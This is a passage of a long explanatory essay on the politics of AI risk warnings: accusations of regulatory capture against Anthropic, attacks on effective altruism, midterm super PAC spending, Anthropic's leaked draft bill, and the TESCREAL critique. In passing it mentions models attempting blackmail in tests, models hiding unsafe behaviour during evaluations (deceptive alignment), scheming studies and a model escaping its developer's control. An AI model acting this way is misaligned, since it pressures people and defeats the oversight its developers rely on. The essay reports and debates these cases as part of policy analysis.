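Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, quoted the essay and replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. Sacks added that Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he thought was hurting startups.

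Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei also rebutted the attack and that the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company.

Anthropic's role in state AI laws is easier to check than its motives. It helped, but "principally responsible" is a large exaggeration. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only in the month the bill became law, after Wiener, three sponsors and the governor's experts had done most of the work. Colorado had already passed an AI law in 2024, which was mainly about discrimination and had little to do with superintelligence.

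In November 2025 Sacks widened the accusation to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who calculated that a few donors linked to effective altruism had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt has mapped hundreds of groups that these donors support and calls them a top-down movement. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that the groups were far more fragmented than that. Some want to pause AI, while others fund technical research at the companies that build it.

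### How "effective altruist" became an insult

In September 2026 the administration began to attack effective altruism by name. The Defense Department's official accounts posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, called it "defective altruism". A White House memo reportedly described the movement as globalist and cultish. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that a memo accused effective altruists of preferring to save "shrimp over families", presumably a reference to the money some of them give to animal welfare.

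Used like this, the label covers people with little in common. It applies to someone who buys bednets and has no opinion about AI, but officials also use it against Amodei's calls for a slowdown, though he rejects the label. Peter Singer at first thought the Pentagon's slogan was satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he points out that donors have given more than $2.6 billion to charities GiveWell recommends, and that GiveWell estimates these donations will save over 340,000 lives. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health had for many years received much more of the movement's money than AI.

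Some critics on the left dislike the movement for other reasons. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argues that the movement's philosophy gives the very rich a moral excuse for gathering wealth and power. The Economist was more sympathetic in an editorial, which Hindustan Times carried as *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*. It thought opponents of AI doomerism found it easier to "play the nerd than the ball", but warned that effective altruists' calculations lead them to some odd conclusions.

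### Trump's changing statements

Trump's administration had become more cautious about AI before the insults began. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of frontier models, and a national security memorandum followed four days later. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the two documents as a move away from the relative freedom Trump had first given the companies. In July the White House was reportedly considering an independent body to vet models.

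Coxon then resigned, and Amodei published his essay. Two days after the essay, on September 14, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026). After meeting AI executives before the midterm elections, he said the industry should police itself because "they love our country", as Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* reports.

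On October 4, however, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November, Reuters quoted Trump in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

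The president's tone changed more than his policy did. The June order was voluntary, and in November he still opposed strong rules. But in under three weeks he had gone from calling the danger a hoax to appointing someone to deal with it, which suggests that he or his advisers no longer thought dismissing it was enough.

### Campaign money on both sides

People worried about AI also give to politicians. In October 2025, Wiener and Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, announced that they were running for Congress. Long posts on LessWrong urged readers to donate, and many commenters said they had given each man the legal maximum of about $7,000. Bores raised $1.2 million on his first day, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*.

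Much larger sums went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they stay independent of the candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light federal rules instead of state ones. Public First wants stricter oversight. Its nonprofit arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Some of that arm's other donors are secret, and Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm that does not have to name its donors.

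Few voters would have learned much about superintelligence from the advertisements. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) quotes one that praised a candidate for standing up to drug companies. Both networks had copied the cryptocurrency industry, which helped friendly candidates in 2024 by talking about issues voters already cared about.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms and at least 41 of its 48 candidates won, while Public First spent more than $63 million and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher win rate does not show that it was better at persuading voters. Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and he lost his primary in June. Wiener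 won a seat in the House.

The industry's spending on AI policy can be compared only roughly with that of donors linked to effective altruism, because the amounts cover different periods and purposes.

| Money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET (2019 and 2021) and RAND (2023) | $112.5 million |
| Good Ventures' donation to Horizon, 2023 | $11.8 million |
| Meta's federal lobbying, 2024 | about $24 million |
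| Meta's planned spending on state elections, 2026 | $65 million |
| Leading the Future, 2026 midterms | at least $54 million |
| Public First, 2026 midterms | more than $63 million |
| AI executives' donations to Trump's super PAC and related projects | more than $220 million |

Good Ventures gave Horizon about half as much in 2023 as Meta alone spent on federal lobbying the next year. The executives' donations to Trump's causes were about twice the think-tank grants. The movement's donors are therefore not outspending everyone else in Washington, but $97 million is a very large sum for one university research centre, and it paid for a lot of expertise in a subject that few others were funding.

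Public First's money is harder to assign to a side. Anthropic is an AI company with a commercial interest in the rules, so its $40 million is industry money even if its founders' fears are sincere. The help either network gives lawmakers comes largely from people who got rich through technology. Brockman eventually said he had no plans to give more to Leading the Future, because it had become a distraction for OpenAI's staff.

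### Whether the warnings changed public opinion

Many Americans were already worried about AI before the warnings of 2026. In December 2022, 38% told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. By August 2023, the share had risen to 52%. Between the two polls, millions of people tried ChatGPT for the first time, and AI scientists and executives signed the statement on extinction. Either could explain the rise. But the share was still about half in 2025, after two more years of warnings and grants, which doesn't fit well with the idea that donors were steadily making the public more afraid.

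Support for AI safety rules was so high that it had little room to grow. In September 2025, Gallup found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). After the 2026 elections, Wiblin reported in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that 67% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly.

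AI probably became more important to voters during 2026. In NBC's exit poll that November, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. More than half said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But that question combines two subjects, so a voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid of extinction would give the same answer.

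Other explanations for public worry about AI are at least as plausible as the warnings. In November 2025, before most of the warnings, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reported that candidates were winning votes by promising to make companies pay more for the energy their data centers use. It also described widespread worry about chatbots that give children dangerous advice. Adelstein told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses, not the dangers that billionaire donors talk about. The hacks of July 2026 then gave people a concrete reason to worry about losing control of AI.

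A poll that questioned the same people just before and just after Coxon's resignation would come closer to measuring the effect of a warning. But two days after he resigned, Anthropic announced that it had stopped several attempts to use its models to develop biological weapons, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. People who became more worried that week could have been reacting to either piece of news.

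Sacks argues that "propaganda money" has reshaped American opinion. He cites polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, but only 39% of Americans did. His numbers match those in a survey by the polling firm Ipsos, which also found shares of 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands. Neither country has had a grant-funded network in its capital on the scale of Washington's, yet people there were about as doubtful as Americans.

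## Whether the warnings serve the companies' interests

Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture its regulators, and many people who don't share his politics also think the warnings are self-serving. Some say the warnings are advertising, because they imply that the product is powerful enough to end the world. Others suspect the companies want rules that they can afford to follow but small competitors can't. A third complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from harms the companies might have to pay for now.

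### Fear as advertising

For years Anthropic could talk about extinction with very little harm to its business. The State of AI, a website about the industry, calls this a form of product differentiation that set Anthropic apart as the careful company. In 2025, CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning* said that alarming disclosures, including Claude's attempts at blackmail in tests, did not seem to have hurt the company's bottom line. Anthropic's revenue then rose from $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the same period of 2026, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026).

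Those figures would look the same if customers ignored the warnings. Businesses provided about 80% of the revenue in 2025, and a company buying software to write code has little reason to want a product that might blackmail its managers. The warnings probably attract recruits more than customers. Coxon joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety.

Most leaders of the biggest technology companies have played down the danger of AI, though they too should have stressed it if fear sold the technology. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia has gained enormously from the AI boom, compared the technology to a microwave oven that year. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings,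 because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

The theory of a Big Tech plot is wrong, but fear may still have helped young companies attract donors and researchers. This suspicion fits Sam Altman best. He wrote a blog post about the threat to humanity in 2015, before OpenAI had raised any money. In late 2023, when ChatGPT already had about 100 million weekly users, he said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct". He may have changed his mind or just no longer needed the argument.

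### The timing of Mythos and of Coxon's resignation

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, and withheld it from general release. On June 1 it submitted a confidential draft of its stock market prospectus (Anthropic, 2026). Coxon resigned on September 8, seven weeks before the public version appeared. To a sceptic, the decision to withhold Mythos and Coxon's resignation both look like free publicity for a company about to sell shares. Coxon expected this reaction and denied in his thread that the warning was a marketing stunt, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

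The timing alone is weak evidence, because people at Anthropic issue warnings often. In the 15 months before Coxon resigned, the company or its leaders produced the blackmail experiment, Amodei's 25% estimate, Jack Clark's "deeply afraid" essay, Amodei's essay of January 2026, the Mythos announcement and a June post on recursive self-improvement. These were never much more than three months apart, so almost any listing date would have had an alarming statement shortly before it.

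Emails showing that Anthropic timed the Mythos announcement to suit the listing would be much better evidence of a plan. So would independent tests finding that Mythos was no more dangerous than models already on sale. A large loss of business would count against a plan, and Amodei says Anthropic lost much of a several-month lead because of the delay, though he is not a neutral judge. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also admitted underestimating how much computing power it would need. If it had too few chips to offer a large new model to everyone, it lost less by delaying than Amodei suggests.

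If the Mythos announcement was meant as advertising, it had an awkward result. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a remarkable shift in the Trump administration's attitude to AI from the announcement. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, US export controls forced Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models on June 12, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Officials may have had other reasons for the controls, but a company that tells the government its product is dangerous risks having that product restricted.

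The theory that Coxon's resignation was a stunt is much weaker. He left before he owned any Anthropic shares, and he wants the company to refuse to pursue recursive self-improvement, which thezvi identifies as the core business plan in its prospectus. Regulators also restrict how a company may promote itself while it prepares to sell shares. These rules did not stop Amodei from publishing an essay four days later, but secretly arranging a viral post through an employee would have put the listing at risk.

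At a Stanford event in November, Coxon called the OpenAI shares he still owned "blood money" but said he liked money, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). After people mocked him online, he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations. Someone with OpenAI shares could gain by damaging Anthropic, but Coxon attacked both companies. Within days, Altman told Fortune that it would be unwise to list OpenAI in 2026, mainly because of growing concern about safety. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) credits Coxon with at least prompting the announcement, though OpenAI may have planned the delay anyway.

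### Rules that only large companies can afford

Safety rules can protect big companies from smaller competitors because much of the cost of complying is the same whatever a company's size. Suppose a law costs each developer $10 million a year. That is 0.03% of revenue for a company with Anthropic's $33.2 billion, but 20% for a startup with $50 million, which might be enough to close it.

Lawmakers can keep AI regulation from harming startups by exempting small firms. California's SB 53 requires only frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's support for that law is therefore poor evidence that it wanted to crush startups. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

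Altman's request to the Senate in May 2023 fits the accusation better. He proposed an agency that would license the most powerful models, and licensing most benefits companies that already have a licence. But the next year OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have set binding rules, which weakens the case that it hoped to profit from strict regulation. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

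Export controls on chips are a clearer case of a policy that fits both a company's beliefs and its interests. Anthropic supports the controls partly because it fears what authoritarian governments would do with powerful AI, but the controls also hold back its Chinese competitors. Commercial interest can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI has the same competitors and, as Mowshowitz notes, has stopped supporting the controls.

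In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals for federal rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that OpenAI's came out the week Altman met congressional leaders. Amodei wanted the government to be able to "block or deter" the deployment of models it considered too risky. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God* replies that he wants to write his own rules, as every chief executive does. Four months later, Politico obtained draft rules written by Anthropic.

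### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would assess the companies and report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The companies could pay these evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

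*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July.

| Subject | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | They need a licence and must meet set standards | They register with the government and can certify themselves |
| Federal power to write further rules | Strong | Almost none |
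| Blocking a dangerous model | Stronger emergency powers | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal judge |
| State laws on frontier AI | Federal law replaces most of them | The same, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
| Company security and risks from automated research | Weaker provisions | Stronger provisions |

The judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that evaluators who certify themselves would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

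Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the thresholds came directly from California law and that a power to halt models needs safeguards against abuse. He said Anthropic would look for ways to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator. He added that the draft lets a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. Mowshowitz accepts that this is a big improvement, but objects that the attack on Hugging Face would have fallen below the thresholds. He thinks the government must be able to stop a frontier model first and argue about it in court afterwards, because some mistakes can't be undone.

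Even specialists who want strong rules disagreed about the draft. Mowshowitz quotes two of them in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Ketan Ramakrishnan called it "astonishingly bad", while Bullock thought it was pretty reasonable and more than other frontier companies had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Bullock also suggested an innocent reason for the weak enforcement, which is that someone who takes safety seriously might still not trust this president with emergency powers over AI companies. Anthropic had good reason for distrust, since the administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and restricted its models in June.

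In the draft, Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement than Congress was already considering, which does not support the theory that it exaggerates the danger to get burdensome rules. But regulatory capture also covers rules that are gentle on the firms they are meant to restrain, which fairly describes a system in which companies pay evaluators who certify themselves. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law, but by October it was circulating a proposal for a weak federal law that would override the states.

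### Whether catastrophe distracts from present harms

The draft's list of dangers also gives some support to the charge of distraction. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that the list leaves out harms such as fraud committed with AI. But the draft preserves state laws on child protection and the ordinary right to sue over harm, so it would not free Anthropic from most of its present liabilities.

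Anthropic had good reason to want a distraction in September 2025, when it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had allegedly taken from pirate sites. The settlement avoided a trial that could have threatened the company's survival. Amodei gave his 25% estimate the same month, but it didn't keep the settlement out of the news. Mint's story about the estimate, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, devotes about half its length to the settlement.

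The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. In experiments published in 2025, they showed news headlines about AI to about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more.

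That is good evidence about readers but weaker evidence about lawmakers, who have limited time. A committee that spends a month on superintelligence can't spend the same month on hiring software. In a piece that Mint carried, a Bloomberg columnist argues that cybersecurity and privacy deserve more worry than an extinction whose probability and path are deeply uncertain. This view of priorities is reasonable, and would be just as reasonable if no company gained from talk of extinction. Concerns about cybersecurity and superintelligence have also begun to overlap. The attack on Hugging Face was both a cybersecurity problem and a failure to control AI.

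### What the warnings have cost

The warnings have also brought the companies legal trouble. On September 18, 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press, claiming that the leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers then get less for their money. The subscribers will have to prove that there was an agreement, since executives can praise the same idea in public without having made one. Amodei evidently saw the legal risk, because he had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

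The lawsuit does point to a plausible commercial motive for a slowdown. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If every company slowed down at once, each could spend less on competing and keep selling its existing models. But Anthropic tells investors that new models drive its revenue, so a slowdown could easily cost it more than it saved.

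Other opponents have used the warnings against the companies. In November several nonprofits sued to block further development of the most advanced models, and Claims Journal reports that they cite company leaders' statements about the danger. Eight states want a court to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. LaCasse (2026) reports that people close to negotiations in the Senate said Coxon's resignation was the main reason for a bipartisan safety bill.

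Anthropic's stock market listing went ahead despite all this. The company sold 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million, at $83 each, above its target range of $70 to $78. That valued it at about $1.5 trillion, although people had talked of $2 trillion in early October. The listing can be used to argue that fear of AI helps the company financially or that it hurts it, since the share price beat the target range but the valuation fell short of the earlier figure.

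The harm the warnings did to the companies is evidence of sincerity only if the companies could foresee it, since warnings meant as advertising could also do unintended harm. The antitrust suit was already under way on November 30, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, so he almost certainly knew of the harm by then.

### Extinction as a risk factor

Anthropic's prospectus, published on October 26, is the most quoted evidence in this argument but among the least useful. The company warns investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models have shown behaviour resembling blackmail. Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mills reports that they total 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

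A company selling shares in the United States has to disclose the main risks. Investors can sue if it leaves out something important, but they can rarely sue over a warning that was too gloomy. By October one of Anthropic's team leaders had publicly put the chance of human extinction above 10%, so its lawyers would have been reckless to omit the subject. A company would include the warning whether it believed in the danger, was exaggerating it, or privately thought the whole idea was nonsense, so the warning's presence is not evidence of which is true.

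The State of AI takes the opposite view, that the warning deserves more weight than a blog post because Anthropic can be held legally liable for it. But the law punishes missing warnings more severely than excessive ones, so liability mostly gives a company a reason to list every possible risk.

The wording is slightly more informative than the length. Thezvi found that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, and thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Many of the warnings concern damage to the business. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that an accident at any AI company could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Anthropic's sales pitch is mostly about benefits. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*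 (2026) counted 42 uses of the capitalised phrase "Company Purpose", which means developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. Anthropic would probably have said more about existential risk if it thought the subject attracted investors.

### How sincere beliefs can be profitable

There is strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe their own warnings. Amodei gave his staff roughly the same estimate in 2022 that he later gave the public, and the fear of superintelligence is decades older than the company. But a company can still benefit from beliefs its staff hold sincerely.

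Suppose 100 engineers think AI could kill everyone. Sixty conclude that nobody should build it, and the other forty conclude that a careful company should build it first. Only those forty apply for jobs at the careful company. Everyone there is sincere and nobody has told them what to think, yet they all hold the opinion that suits their employer. The company can then promote those who argue for that opinion best and publish their essays. Their shares in the company also make them rich, which gives them another reason not to reconsider.

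The engineers who stayed away from Anthropic are just as afraid of AI, so the company's interests explain little of the fear. Those interests better explain the conclusion that the right response is to build AI. A claim that Anthropic must stay at the frontier therefore warrants more suspicion than a claim that AI is dangerous. Evan Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is especially credible because it doesn't obviously help his employer.

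Anthropic held back Mythos, but it released a new Opus model ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace. The company's spending is a better guide to its priorities than its statements. In one July week that Anthropic sampled, safety work received about 6% of its research computing power, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). Some safety research needs little computing power, so the share of money or staff could be higher.

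On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would not give in to business pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The founders' special share makes this promise more credible, because outside shareholders cannot outvote them. The pressure from Anthropic's computing bills is harder to resist. The company can pay the $69.8 billion due within a year from its cash, but it needs customers to keep buying newer models to meet the rest of its commitments.

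## Whether ideology and insularity distort the debate

Many critics accept that people at AI companies sincerely fear superintelligence but distrust the source of that fear. Some trace it to an ideology with roots in eugenics. Others blame a closed community whose members mostly review one another's work. Still others object that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. These criticisms don't concern financial motives, so they apply as much to a philosopher who owns no shares in an AI company as to Anthropic's founders.

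### The TESCREAL thesis

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres introduced the acronym TESCREAL for seven sets of ideas that they think drive the race to build AGI.

| Letter | Name | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| T | Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome the limits of the body, mind and lifespan |
| E | Extropianism | A 1990s community that hoped to upload minds to computers and settle other planets |
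| S | Singularitarianism | Superhuman AI is coming, and people should help to bring it about |
| C | Cosmism | Humans will merge with technology and spread through the universe |
| R | Rationalism | The community around LessWrong |
| E | Effective altruism | The movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers |
| L | Longtermism | Effects on the far future should weigh heavily in moral decisions |

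In a 2024 First Monday paper, Gebru and Torres argue that the goal of building AGI grew out of the Anglo-American eugenics tradition, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They claim that racism, ableism and similar attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of safety to avoid accountability for systems that harm marginalized groups and centralize power. They want researchers to build AI for defined tasks instead, because they think it is possible to develop safety protocols for such systems.

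One link to eugenics is Julian Huxley, an evolutionary biologist and outspoken eugenicist who popularized the term "transhumanism" in 1957, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* Torres, who used to write about the future alongside leading transhumanists and now identifies as an "ardent apostate", considers transhumanism the core of the bundle.

The thesis puts "doomers," who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, in the same bundle as their bitter opponents, the accelerationists, who want to build it as fast as possible. Torres calls this a family dispute because both sides hope that humanity's descendants will colonize space and differ mainly over whether society is ready for superintelligence.

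Yudkowsky's career supports part of this account. In 2000, the year he co-founded his institute, he wrote that the singularity was a good thing and that people should help make it happen. He later became the best-known opponent of building superintelligence. Altman has said that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. So the two camps share people, vocabulary and history. But Yudkowsky kept his hopes for the far future when he turned against building superintelligence, so those hopes evidently don't determine what a person thinks should happen now.

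The link to eugenics has little bearing on whether superintelligence is dangerous. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also helped develop regression, which statisticians still use. In 1951, six years before Huxley popularized transhumanism, Turing already expected that machines would take control. History can still help people find mistakes in the argument. Eugenicists ranked people by intelligence as if it were a single quantity, and anyone who pictures superintelligence as an enormous IQ may be repeating their error. Bostrom's version of the argument avoids this error because it requires only a machine that is very good at prediction and planning.

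History also cannot show that discriminatory attitudes are widespread among people who build AGI today, which would take a survey of them. Transformer notes that LessWrong hosts posts about transhumanism and "techno-eugenics", so the connection is not purely historical, but a few posts do not show what most of the site's readers think.

The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, a leading accelerationist, share some unusual assumptions. Both think human minds are not unique, the future will get very strange very quickly, and intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one belief in the bundle as holding all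 of them, although many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

Brennan described a wider disagreement between the two men in an interview with Religion News Service in 2026. They said that Andreessen expects AI to change the world in the way the internet did, whereas many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make everyone immortal. If that is right, Andreessen hardly believes in superintelligence, and the bundle contains people who disagree about both whether superintelligence is coming and whether it would be catastrophic.

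TESCREAL therefore describes a social world fairly, but it is a poor guide to what any person in it believes. The label does not even clearly separate Torres from the doomers. Torres thinks that any attempt to build this technological utopia will end in human extinction and, according to Brennan, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky wants much the same policy for different reasons. Torres expects even a successful superintelligence to push our species aside, and does not think a person survives as a digital copy.

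Adam Becker, an astrophysicist turned science writer, attacks the same group of ideas in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. He argues that they let billionaires present the growth of their companies as a moral duty, and that many of the promised technologies will not work. The second argument is more relevant to the danger than a history of the ideas, because superintelligence is dangerous only if it can be built. However, his doubts about settling Mars are irrelevant to whether AI can automate AI research.

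### The comparison with religion

Torres grew up in an evangelical family and has said that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". Torres likens the singularity to the Rapture, visions of AI apocalypse to the final judgment, and freezing the dead so that later technology can revive them to resurrection. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain, compares doomers and accelerationists to rival denominations.

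People with very different politics make the comparison to religion. *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith* (Sammons, 2026), an article in a Catholic magazine, calls the movement "an ape of Catholicism". *Red Lines* (Wallens, 2026) says the industry's talk of apocalypse conceals reactionary aims. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026) calls the beliefs behind AGI "cult-like" and objects that mainstream debate now treats many conclusions drawn from them as settled fact.

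Accelerationists also accuse their opponents of belonging to a religion. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home, injuring nobody. The suspect had cited Yudkowsky's influence, and Andreessen wrote that the preachers of "an apocalypse cult" were responsible for violence by their followers. Yudkowsky and most other safety advocates denounced the attack, and the suspect's parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. Since Andreessen makes the religion accusation against Yudkowsky and Torres makes it against Andreessen, it does little to identify who is mistaken.

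A prediction can also be true even if it resembles a religious one. People who warn of nuclear war are warning about weapons that exist, though they too describe an apocalypse that humanity can escape by changing its ways.

The comparison is more useful if it leads people to ask what evidence would change a believer's mind. Some reasoning about AI safety leaves little room for such evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a July 2026 proposal by Keivan Navaie to raise the field's standards, warns that advanced models may hide unsafe behaviour during tests. It concludes that "an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deceptive alignment", in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. No test could reassure someone who treats both a pass and a fail as evidence of danger.

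Under Bayes' rule, which rationalists prize, passing a test and failing it can't both be evidence that a model is deceptive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and that deceptive models pass a certain test 90% of the time and honest ones 99%. A failure raises the chance of deception to about 53%, and a pass lowers it to about 9%, so a pass is weak evidence of honesty. If deceptive models passed more often than honest ones, a pass would be evidence of deception, but a failure would then be evidence of honesty.

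### How the field checks its own work

Some safety researchers have good reasons to avoid academic publishing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science is also unreliable, partly because overworked academics increasingly leave it to ChatGPT.

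Other reasons for not publishing in ordinary machine learning venues are worse. In 2023 AI professor David Krueger listed the reasons that researchers outside universities usually gave him. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them.

Isolation can affect what researchers study. Many newcomers have taken up mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called this enthusiasm "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Academics who study language processing complain that the newcomers keep reinventing existing methods.

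Some researchers, quoted in Transformer, compared studies of "scheming" AI to attempts about fifty years ago to teach apes language. They worry that a small, tight-knit group of people who already fear rogue AI will see it too readily in ambiguous behaviour. Because they take scheming seriously themselves, they want stricter evidence.

Much of the field also depends on the same donors. Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder, had put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" between January 2024 and the time of the report. A donor can shape opinion in a field without punishing sceptics, because if it mostly supports people who think the danger is serious, more of them will stay and publish.

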